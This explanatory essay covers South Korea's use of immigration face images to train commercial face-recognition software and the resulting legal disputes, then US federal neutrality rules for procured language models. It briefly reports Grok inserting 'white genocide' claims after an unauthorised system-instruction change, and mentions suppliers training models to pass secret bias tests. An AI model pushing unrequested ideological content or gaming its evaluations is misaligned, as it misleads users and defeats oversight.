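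*Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIPA, the state agency that oversaw the project, valued the ministry's face data at 500 billion to 1 trillion won. NIPA estimated that companies collecting their own training images would need individual consent and would pay 20,000 to 100,000 won per person. It expected the technology to spread to banking and shopping. Several of the report's writers belong to digital rights groups that campaigned against the project, but the ministry confirmed the figure they give for Korean travellers.

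The project started with 320 million immigration records and kept those with usable photographs, 57.6 million records of Koreans and 120 million of foreigners. The companies received the face images along with passport numbers, nationality, birth year and sex. The images were converted into machine-readable facial data and sorted by continent of origin and age group.

These are counts of records, and a frequent traveller could appear many times. About 55% of the records passed the filter. If every photograph had the same independent chance of passing, someone with four records would have had a probability of

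$$1-(1-0.555)^4 \approx 0.96$$

of being in the data at least once. The true figure would be lower if one person's photographs tended to be of similar quality.

The companies trained their software in a laboratory that the government had set up. Chang and colleagues count 12 companies, while Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* reports 24. The companies did not have clear service contracts. The government planned to let them all train first and then choose those with the best results, so a company that was not chosen would still have improved its software using the ministry's data.

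### How the public found out

The ministries announced the project in 2019, but their press release did not disclose the data collection, according to Biometric Update's *Seoul shares face biometrics of 170M travelers with private firms*. The newspaper Hankyoreh revealed the data collection on 21 October 2021, using documents that the justice ministry had given to Park Joo-min, a member of parliament. In November, six civil-society groups called for a halt to the project, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups demand halt to South Korea facial recognition surveillance project*. The training ended in December.

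Campaigners then tried two kinds of request. One was under the freedom-of-information law, and from it they learned how many foreigners' records the project had used and which years those records covered, according to 손, a reporter for a Korean legal news site. The article gives two starting dates for the foreigners' records, March 2005 and August 2010, but one of them is probably for Koreans' records. Both sets of records ran to October 2021.

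About 20 Koreans and foreigners asked whether the project had used their records, but the ministry did not tell them, saying it could not identify anyone from facial data alone. This answer is odd because the ministry was building a system to identify people by their faces. It would be credible only if someone had separated the passport numbers from the images before training, and Chang and colleagues list those numbers among the data that the companies received.

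### The regulator's decision

The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, investigated the Incheon Airport case from December 2021 to April 2022. *Insights from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) sets out the commission's reasoning step by step.

The commission treated a face photograph as ordinary personal information, but it treated the features that software extracts from the photograph as sensitive information. Korean law lets an organisation process sensitive information only with the person's consent or where another statute requires or permits it. Nobody had asked the travellers for consent, so the ministry needed a statute. The commission accepted the Immigration Act as the legal basis, because it lets officials collect biometric data and use it for entry and departure inspections.

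The commission then considered whether training fell within the purpose for which the ministry had collected the images. The Immigration Act aims at safe border control and allows a machine to replace an ordinary inspection. The commission reasoned that a face-recognition system served that aim, and that training it was therefore part of the original purpose. Norway's regulator took a stricter view the same year, doubting that a rule about sick-leave meetings allowed an agency to train a model.

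The commission also had to classify the companies' role, because Korean law distinguishes between providing data to a third party and outsourcing a task to a contractor. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that a recipient with an "independent interest" in the data, beyond its fee, is not merely a contractor. Judges also consider who supervises the recipient and who actually uses the data. The commission found that the companies had no independent interest and classed the arrangement as outsourcing.

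An organisation that outsources the handling of personal data must publish the task and the contractor's name where people can easily find them. US agencies have a somewhat similar duty to list disclosures to contractors among their routine uses. Lee and colleagues report that the ministry failed to publish these details, while Chang and colleagues describe the offence as a delay.

The commission also looked at hundreds of cameras that the ministry had installed at airports to collect footage for detecting "abnormal behaviour". It decided that recognising faces or movements in such footage required separate legal authority. But the ministry had removed the cameras once the project became public and never used the footage, so the commission did not rule on whether this part of the project was lawful.

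### A fine of one million won

The fine was one won per 178 records. At NIPA's lowest estimate, the whole fine would have paid for training images of 50 people.

A year earlier the commission had fined ScatterLab, the maker of the chatbot Iruda, 103.3 million won for eight violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. In 2026 it also fined a public body, the Rural Development Administration, 168 million won. Digital Today reports that the agency had accepted a contractor's written assurance that it held no data, and had not checked that the contractor had destroyed the data. These cases involved different breaches, so they do not prove that the commission was lenient towards the justice ministry. The ministry's penalty was smaller largely because the commission found the training lawful, which left only a missing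 notice to punish.

Even with a proper notice in 2019, travellers would have had no right to refuse, because outsourcing does not require consent. But the notice could have mattered much more than the fine suggests. Public pressure ended the project within about ten weeks of the newspaper report, months before the commission finished its investigation and upheld the training. A notice on a ministry website might not have attracted as much attention as the report did.

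### Whose interest the training served

Before the decision, the ministries publicly defended the project. They did not deny that companies had trained on the images. They argued that the work served immigration control and was outsourcing that needed no consent, the legal news site 한국법률일보 reported in January 2022.

The critics replied that the ministry had collected the images to check travellers' identities and that improving an AI system was a separate purpose. Chang and colleagues also point to the Immigration Act, which lets officials use biometric data "for entry inspections" and "for departure inspections". They take this wording to mean comparing one traveller with that traveller's own record, whereas the planned system would have searched for a face among many and followed people as they moved.

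The commission's reading is defensible for software that only the immigration service would use, because a law that allows machines to inspect travellers would achieve little if nobody could build the machines. But this reasoning only justifies allowing some training. It doesn't show whether the ministry needed 170 million records or whether a dozen companies needed access to them.

The finding that the companies had no interest of their own is harder to defend. If the benefits office pays one firm to build its fraud model from the 10,000 case files, and the firm hands over the model and keeps nothing, that is ordinary outsourcing. But suppose the office lets twelve firms use the files to improve software that each already sells, and promises to buy from the best. The eleven firms that lose have done no work the office will use, and they gain only better software. The Korean project looks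 much more like the second arrangement. Chang told reporters that many of the companies had also obtained patents, and that the ministry could not name a single firm as its contractor.

If the commission had decided that the ministry was providing data to third parties for their own use, the ministry would have needed consent or a legal basis for doing so, and a statute about inspecting travellers would have been a weak one.

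Lee and colleagues also criticize Korean law more broadly for not specifying how clearly another statute must permit the use of sensitive information. The law offers seven grounds for using ordinary personal information and only two for sensitive information, which ought to make sensitive information harder to use, but one of those two is permission under another statute. Lee and colleagues would follow European human rights law in requiring more specific authority for deeper intrusions, especially when an agency uses sensitive data without people's cooperation.

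### The destroyed images and the constitutional complaint

The ministry destroyed the training images in March 2022, while the commission was still investigating, and closed the laboratory. People whose access requests the ministry had refused took the dispute to a mediation committee, which dismissed it because the data no longer existed. The groups had also asked the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, to examine the project, but it closed the case for insufficient grounds.

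Deleting the data, as privacy campaigners usually want agencies to do, also removed the evidence of whose images the companies had used. The ministry could have destroyed the images and kept a list of the record numbers until the disputes were over. At eight bytes each, 177.6 million numbers take up only 1.4 gigabytes. Even without a list, if the ministry still had the original immigration records, it could have checked whether a person's photograph would have passed the filter.

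The deletion also helped end the court case. Travellers filed two constitutional complaints between December 2021 and July 2022, arguing that the project violated their dignity, privacy and right to control information about themselves. On 26 February 2026 the Constitutional Court unanimously dismissed the complaints without deciding whether the training had been constitutional. According to Asia Business Daily, the court reasoned that the complainants no longer had an interest for it to protect, because the training had ended, the images had been deleted and the justice minister had no plans for a similar project.

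That reasoning addresses the images better than the models. Chang and colleagues could not establish what the companies were supposed to do with their trained algorithms or what any agreement allowed. If the companies kept the algorithms, deleting the images did not undo the training. The commission had found the training lawful, so it could not order the models destroyed as a remedy for unlawful training.

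### A new exception for AI development

On 20 August 2026 South Korea's parliament amended the privacy law to allow wider reuse of personal data for AI. Until then, an organisation could use lawfully collected data for a new purpose only if it had consent or a legal basis, or if it pseudonymised or anonymised the data (日高 2026, *韓国、AI開発向け個人情報の特例が国会通過*). Some projects could get a temporary exemption under a "regulatory sandbox", normally for two years and at most four.

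The amendment allows such reuse outside the sandbox, under conditions listed in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026). The developer must be unable to do the job properly with pseudonymised or anonymous data, the project must meet a public or social need, the developer must take stronger safety measures, and the commission must approve the use. *AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과* (방, 2026) gives self-driving cars as an example of AI that needs more than pseudonymised data, because they have to learn from pedestrians' posture and small movements.

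The exception takes effect on 9 March 2027 (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*). The commission published a draft decree on 23 November 2026 that would require developers to appoint a responsible officer and destroy the data when they no longer need it. If the technology poses a high privacy risk, developers would also have to assess that risk beforehand and strictly control access (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려… 개인정보위, 개정 시행령 입법 예고*).

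The commission examined the airport project only after a newspaper had exposed it. A vote before training would have been a real improvement, because the commission could have asked why so many companies needed the images and what they would keep. The main conditions do not include notifying the people in the data, although the safety measures could. 권, a patent attorney, similarly observes that the patients, pedestrians and callers whose data developers use in the sandbox never applied to take part.

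The exception also leaves the existing legal grounds in place. The commission reasoned in 2022 that the justice ministry was not using the images for a new purpose. By that reasoning, the ministry could train a similar system under the Immigration Act without asking for a vote. Other agencies could try the same argument. South Korea's police, for example, plan a data centre where they can train AI on the data they collect, and they could describe that training as part of policing.

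## US neutrality rules for language models and who may contest them

The travellers in South Korea objected to the use of their photographs, but people can also object to the values built into a government's model, such as the words it uses for a disputed policy or the questions it declines to answer. Since December 2025, US federal agencies buying language models have had to require in new contracts that the models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers have already persuaded one agency to soften its version of this requirement, but people who use a government chatbot have far fewer ways to object.

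### How values get into a language model

A developer's choice of training text affects a model's wording even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a developer collects 900 documents that use the term "illegal alien" and 600 that use "undocumented immigrant". A model trained on all of them will tend to use "illegal alien" about 60% of the time. If a quality filter then removes half of the 900 because they come from badly edited websites, that term's share of the documents falls to 450 in 1,050, or 43%.

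Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This can exaggerate a majority. If a share $q$ of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model used to give both equally often, the standard method aims for a model that gives A with probability

$$\frac{q^{1/\beta}}{q^{1/\beta}+(1-q)^{1/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If 70% of raters prefer A, the model gives that answer 70% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, but 84% of the time when it is 0.5.

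Developers can also write the values down. In constitutional AI, a method the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges answers against a list of principles, replacing some of the human raters. Outsiders can read such a list more easily than thousands of ratings, though it doesn't show how the model will apply a principle to a hard case.

Finally, whoever runs the model can give it system instructions, a text it receives before every conversation, and can change them in minutes without retraining the model. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to these instructions, which no description of Grok's training data would have revealed.

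### The order and its two principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, attacking "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in the pictures it generated. Google's Gemini did this in February 2024, which Google blamed on how it had tuned the model to show a range of people.

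Agencies may buy only language models developed in line with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A neutral model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

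The neutrality principle is narrower than it sounds. It applies only to what developers do "intentionally", so it would not cover a quality filter that happened to remove one side's vocabulary. A developer may also build in a political judgement if it does so openly. The order directs the budget office to let suppliers meet this part of the principle by disclosing system instructions, specifications or test results.

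### What suppliers must hand over

The budget office, OMB, issued its guidance on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model: an acceptable use policy, "model, system, and/or data cards", guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. National security systems are exempt. So are models under free open-source licences, though agencies should still check them.

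The words "and/or" mean that a supplier need not describe its training data separately. Vought observes that few suppliers produce all three kinds of card, and a model card often contains only a summary of the training process. An agency that wants more can ask about steps that affect accuracy, system instructions, content filters, bias test results, any training done abroad and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Neither list specifically includes the sources of the training text. California's AB 2013 therefore requires a company to publish more about its sources than the federal government must request in private.

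An agency that develops its own language model should document how it trained and evaluated the model. The benefits office would have to consider doing so if it fine-tuned a model on old decision letters, but M-26-04 does not require it to publish that documentation.

If a model breaks the principles, the agency first gives the supplier a chance to fix it. If the supplier refuses, the agency can terminate the contract and, under the order, charge the supplier the cost of removing the system. Agencies need to amend older contracts only where practicable. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 in *Lawfare* for weak scrutiny of existing contracts and for letting suppliers evaluate themselves. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

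### How agencies applied the principles in 2026

In February the IRS added both principles to its staff manual, where they apply to AI the agency designs as well as AI it buys.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers with a clause attached, took effect on its release on 8 May. It covers much more than deliberate manipulation, since a model's default answers must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Read literally, this would count against a model that called the earth round, because the answer disadvantages the view that it is flat. The rule's effect therefore depends on how officials apply it alongside the duty to be accurate. Suppliers must test for bias, recheck every year and correct problems at their own expense. If they fail to, the department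 can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the supplier's performance evaluation or end the contract.

The Energy clause also covers training data more directly than OMB's minimum list. A supplier must document "data characteristics where reasonably knowable" and give notice before it makes important changes to its training sources, so far as it knows and can disclose them. The clause also requires a "data card or equivalent", which describes privacy, security and data handling but need not identify the text the model learned from. The clause does not apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the national laboratories.

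The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, so its wording affects far more suppliers. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. A second draft in June dropped that qualification and required suppliers to "ensure" compliance. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the June draft also listed the ways ideology might enter a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and system instructions.

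More than 75 comments followed. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, replied that many of its members only resell or integrate other companies' models and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the data company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control.

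The version that GSA adopted at the end of September requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, and it drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. GSA also capped what a supplier must pay towards removing a system at 25% of the order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

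| Text | Supplier's duty on neutrality | Chance to comment |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | Comply with both principles | None provided |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to comply | 28 days, after an extension |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Ensure that default answers are neutral | None provided |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance | 47 days |
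| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to answer factually | Promised before a formal rule |

GSA's clause also gives suppliers a modest reason to publish training data. They do not have to pass certain rules on foreign control down to subcontractors for a "fully open model". *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes this as a model whose code, parameters and training, validation and testing datasets are all public. A model with only its parameters published does not qualify.

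M-26-04 still requires agencies to put both principles into their contracts, so an agency that uses GSA's softer clause may have to add neutrality wording. In a memo of 20 October, the Pentagon reminded its buyers that compliance is mandatory and gave them template wording to adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### The contracts exception

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) exempts from notice and comment any matter "relating to agency management or personnel" or to "contracts". M-26-04 fits both descriptions because in it a White House office tells agencies how to manage their purchases. The APA does not apply to the order itself, since the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Act.

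The usual argument for the contracts exception, that government should be able to buy vehicles and paper about as quickly as a company can, is much weaker for a product that answers the public's questions on the government's behalf.

Congress has limited the exception in a separate procurement statute (41 U.S.C. 1707). An agency must normally publish a procurement policy for comment 60 days before it takes effect if the policy has a significant effect outside the agency or significant costs for contractors. The agency can postpone this only in urgent and compelling circumstances. A supplier could argue that the Energy Department should have published its clause for comment first, because testing, yearly checks and free repairs cost money. The department might answer that it was only passing on duties OMB had already created.

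GSA has a better defence. It released its March draft through an update to its standing contracts rather than through traditional rulemaking (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026), but it published the June draft in the *Federal Register* and invited anyone to respond. That notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether a formal rule would follow. GSA then adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it change the terms for a whole category of contracts before it amends the regulations. The clause took effect 124 days after the June notice, with wording that differed from the draft.

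Public comments changed GSA's clause, but people could comment only on what suppliers owe the government. The draft did not contain the instructions for any particular chatbot, so a benefits claimant could not have objected to them. M-25-21 requires agencies to seek public feedback and offer appeals only for high-impact uses, which may not include a chatbot that merely answers questions.

### Who could sue

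Suppliers have the best chance of contesting these rules. A company that intends to bid can protest the terms of a solicitation, and one that loses its contract can dispute the termination. Palantir has also argued that GSA lacks the authority to issue a government-wide rule.

A supplier might also challenge the president's authority to impose the neutrality rules. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), a federal appeals court held that President Biden had probably exceeded his powers under procurement law by requiring contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19. The neutrality rules are easier to defend because they concern the quality of what the government is buying.

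A free-speech challenge would depend on how a supplier can comply. The government may choose which speech it pays for, but the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) that it may not use funding to control what recipients say elsewhere. The order applies to how a company developed its model, and training a separate model for the government would be expensive. If a company had to retrain its only model, its private customers would also get the version that officials preferred. If it could comply by changing the system instructions for government customers alone, its free-speech claim would be much weaker.

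Users are in a far weaker position. The order expressly gives no one a right to enforce it. A user who received a slanted answer would also have to show concrete harm, such as a benefit lost because the chatbot gave false information, but that complaint would be about accuracy and would not need a neutrality rule. Courts might also treat a chatbot's answers as the government's own speech, and under *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009) the First Amendment does not require government speech to be neutral.

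### Requests for suppliers' documents

Anyone can ask an agency for the cards and test results a supplier has handed over. If the supplier has already posted a document online, the agency has no good reason to withhold it. For unpublished documents, the supplier will probably rely on FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information. GSA's March draft would have helped the supplier, because it included a promise not to disclose confidential documents unless specifically required by law. FOIA is such a requirement, but the promise would still be evidence that the supplier expected secrecy.

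Whether a document is exempt from FOIA also depends on how the agency received it. Another statute protects proposals submitted in a competition from FOIA requests unless the agency writes them into the contract, and a similar one covers the Pentagon. Harper reports that the Pentagon's guidance suggests making suppliers' documentation a formal part of their proposals. An unpublished data card submitted with a bid could therefore be exempt, while the status of one submitted a month later would be open to dispute. Suppliers might also withhold the most interesting details. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft let them leave trade secrets out of their documentation, and FOIA does not apply to records that an agency never received.

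A requester might do better to ask for records that officials wrote themselves. M-26-04 requires agencies to have a process for staff to report answers that violate the principles. Those reports would show what officials consider biased, and they contain few of the supplier's secrets.

### Protect Democracy's suit over model testing

The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for records about how the government reviews powerful AI models before their release. The suit tests whether outsiders can see an unpublished standard that officials apply to AI companies, though it does not concern the neutrality rules.

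In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary review process and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, later named GOLD EAGLE. On 3 August the White House told reporters that the review framework was complete. According to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a statement by one of the group's lawyers, the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, the companies that had agreed to it or its legal basis, although it reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified.

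Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, the legal authority for both programmes, the companies involved and the terms on which they cooperate with GOLD EAGLE. It also asked for expedited processing, which agencies must grant or refuse within 10 days. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days. The White House science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment. The Treasury and a Commerce Department bureau had not acknowledged their requests when the group went to court on 1 September.

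The group wanted the records before Congress decided whether to renew a cybersecurity law due to expire on 30 September. El-Mallawany warned that an ordinary request can take many months, and the debate would be over by then.

The request for the framework's text looks strong. FOIA exempts officials' internal deliberations from disclosure, but the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that this exemption does not cover a policy once an agency has adopted it. An agency that suspended a chatbot for failing its neutrality tests would therefore find it hard to call those tests deliberation. Protect Democracy did not ask how any model had scored, so even a complete victory would not reveal that.

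### Who decides what is neutral

The case for the rules is that a clerk in a benefits office should not lecture claimants about politics, and taxpayers can reasonably expect the same of software they pay for. The order does not regulate what companies sell to private customers, and it lets companies choose how to comply.

The main objection is that officials decide what counts as neutral. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending employers about 5,000 invented CVs. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A truth-seeking model should report that result if someone asks about discrimination in hiring. But the order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" in its definition of DEI, so a cautious supplier might train its model to avoid discussing the possible causes.

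Defenders could answer that describing research is not manipulation, and that M-26-04 dropped the order's reference to DEI. But the IRS manual kept it. A future administration could also keep the rule against dogma and change which ideas count as dogma. Vagueness troubles some procurement lawyers too. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a comment on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, objects that the strategy makes "model objectivity" a main buying standard without defining it.

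In a prompt-pair test, an agency asks a model the same question twice and changes only one detail, such as the political party. Suppose the model refuses only the Republican version in 12 of 200 pairs and only the Democratic version in 4. A model that treated the parties alike would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 13. The supplier could reasonably ask for a longer test, but only if it knew the questions.

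GSA's June draft would have let the government keep its test questions secret until it relied on them to penalise a supplier. Secrecy stops companies from training their models to pass, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the paired questions are fair. Publishing each set after use would solve most of that problem.

### Letting the public choose

Many of the values that matter to claimants have nothing to do with political parties. If the benefits office instructed its chatbot to mention appeals only when asked about them, the neutrality rules would not prevent this, yet it could harm claimants more than any political slant.

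The office could publish such instructions in draft, take comments and answer them. The APA allows this even where it does not require it. If the office adopted the main principles as a binding rule, it would have to follow them until it amended the rule, and a court could hold it to them, whereas it could change guidance the next day. A binding rule would be slow to update, so it would suit a few lasting principles, such as always mentioning the right to appeal, better than the full instructions.

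In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued more broadly that agencies should use the procedures of policymaking for the design choices in machine-learning systems, and should choose systems that people can question while they are in use. They observed that agencies often buy these systems as if they were equipment, although the design settles questions that officials would otherwise have to decide. Suppliers then make policy without public participation or a reasoned record. Mulligan and Bamberger's argument fits the appeals instruction very well, but it would not bind an agency by itself, because the contracts exception remains law. An agency can give up the exception, but it can also reclaim it, as the health department did.

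Gilad Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) goes further and proposes that citizens deliberate on an AI constitution. Abiri thinks a company's written principles are better than hidden ones but lack democratic legitimacy. "AI courts" would apply the public constitution to particular cases, producing examples for developers to use in training. Congress would have to enact this proposal to bind federal agencies. It could do that fairly easily for models that agencies buy or build, but a law imposing public principles on every private developer would face free-speech objections at least as serious as xAI's.

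In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, published the results of a small experiment in letting the public help choose a chatbot's principles. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population's age, sex, income and geography, voted on principles and could propose their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements and turned those with broad support into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

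The researchers then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests and reflected similar political views. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. The participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, and the researchers left such statements out of the public's constitution.

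The experiment did not bind Anthropic, which later took one principle from it, on disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. A federal agency would find it hard to promise participants more. A citizens' committee set up to advise an agency can only advise, unless a statute or the president provides otherwise. An agency also generally needs OMB's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more members of the public. The agency could write the participants' principles into a supplier's contract, but it could remove them at the next renewal, and the people who voted for them would not be parties to the contract.
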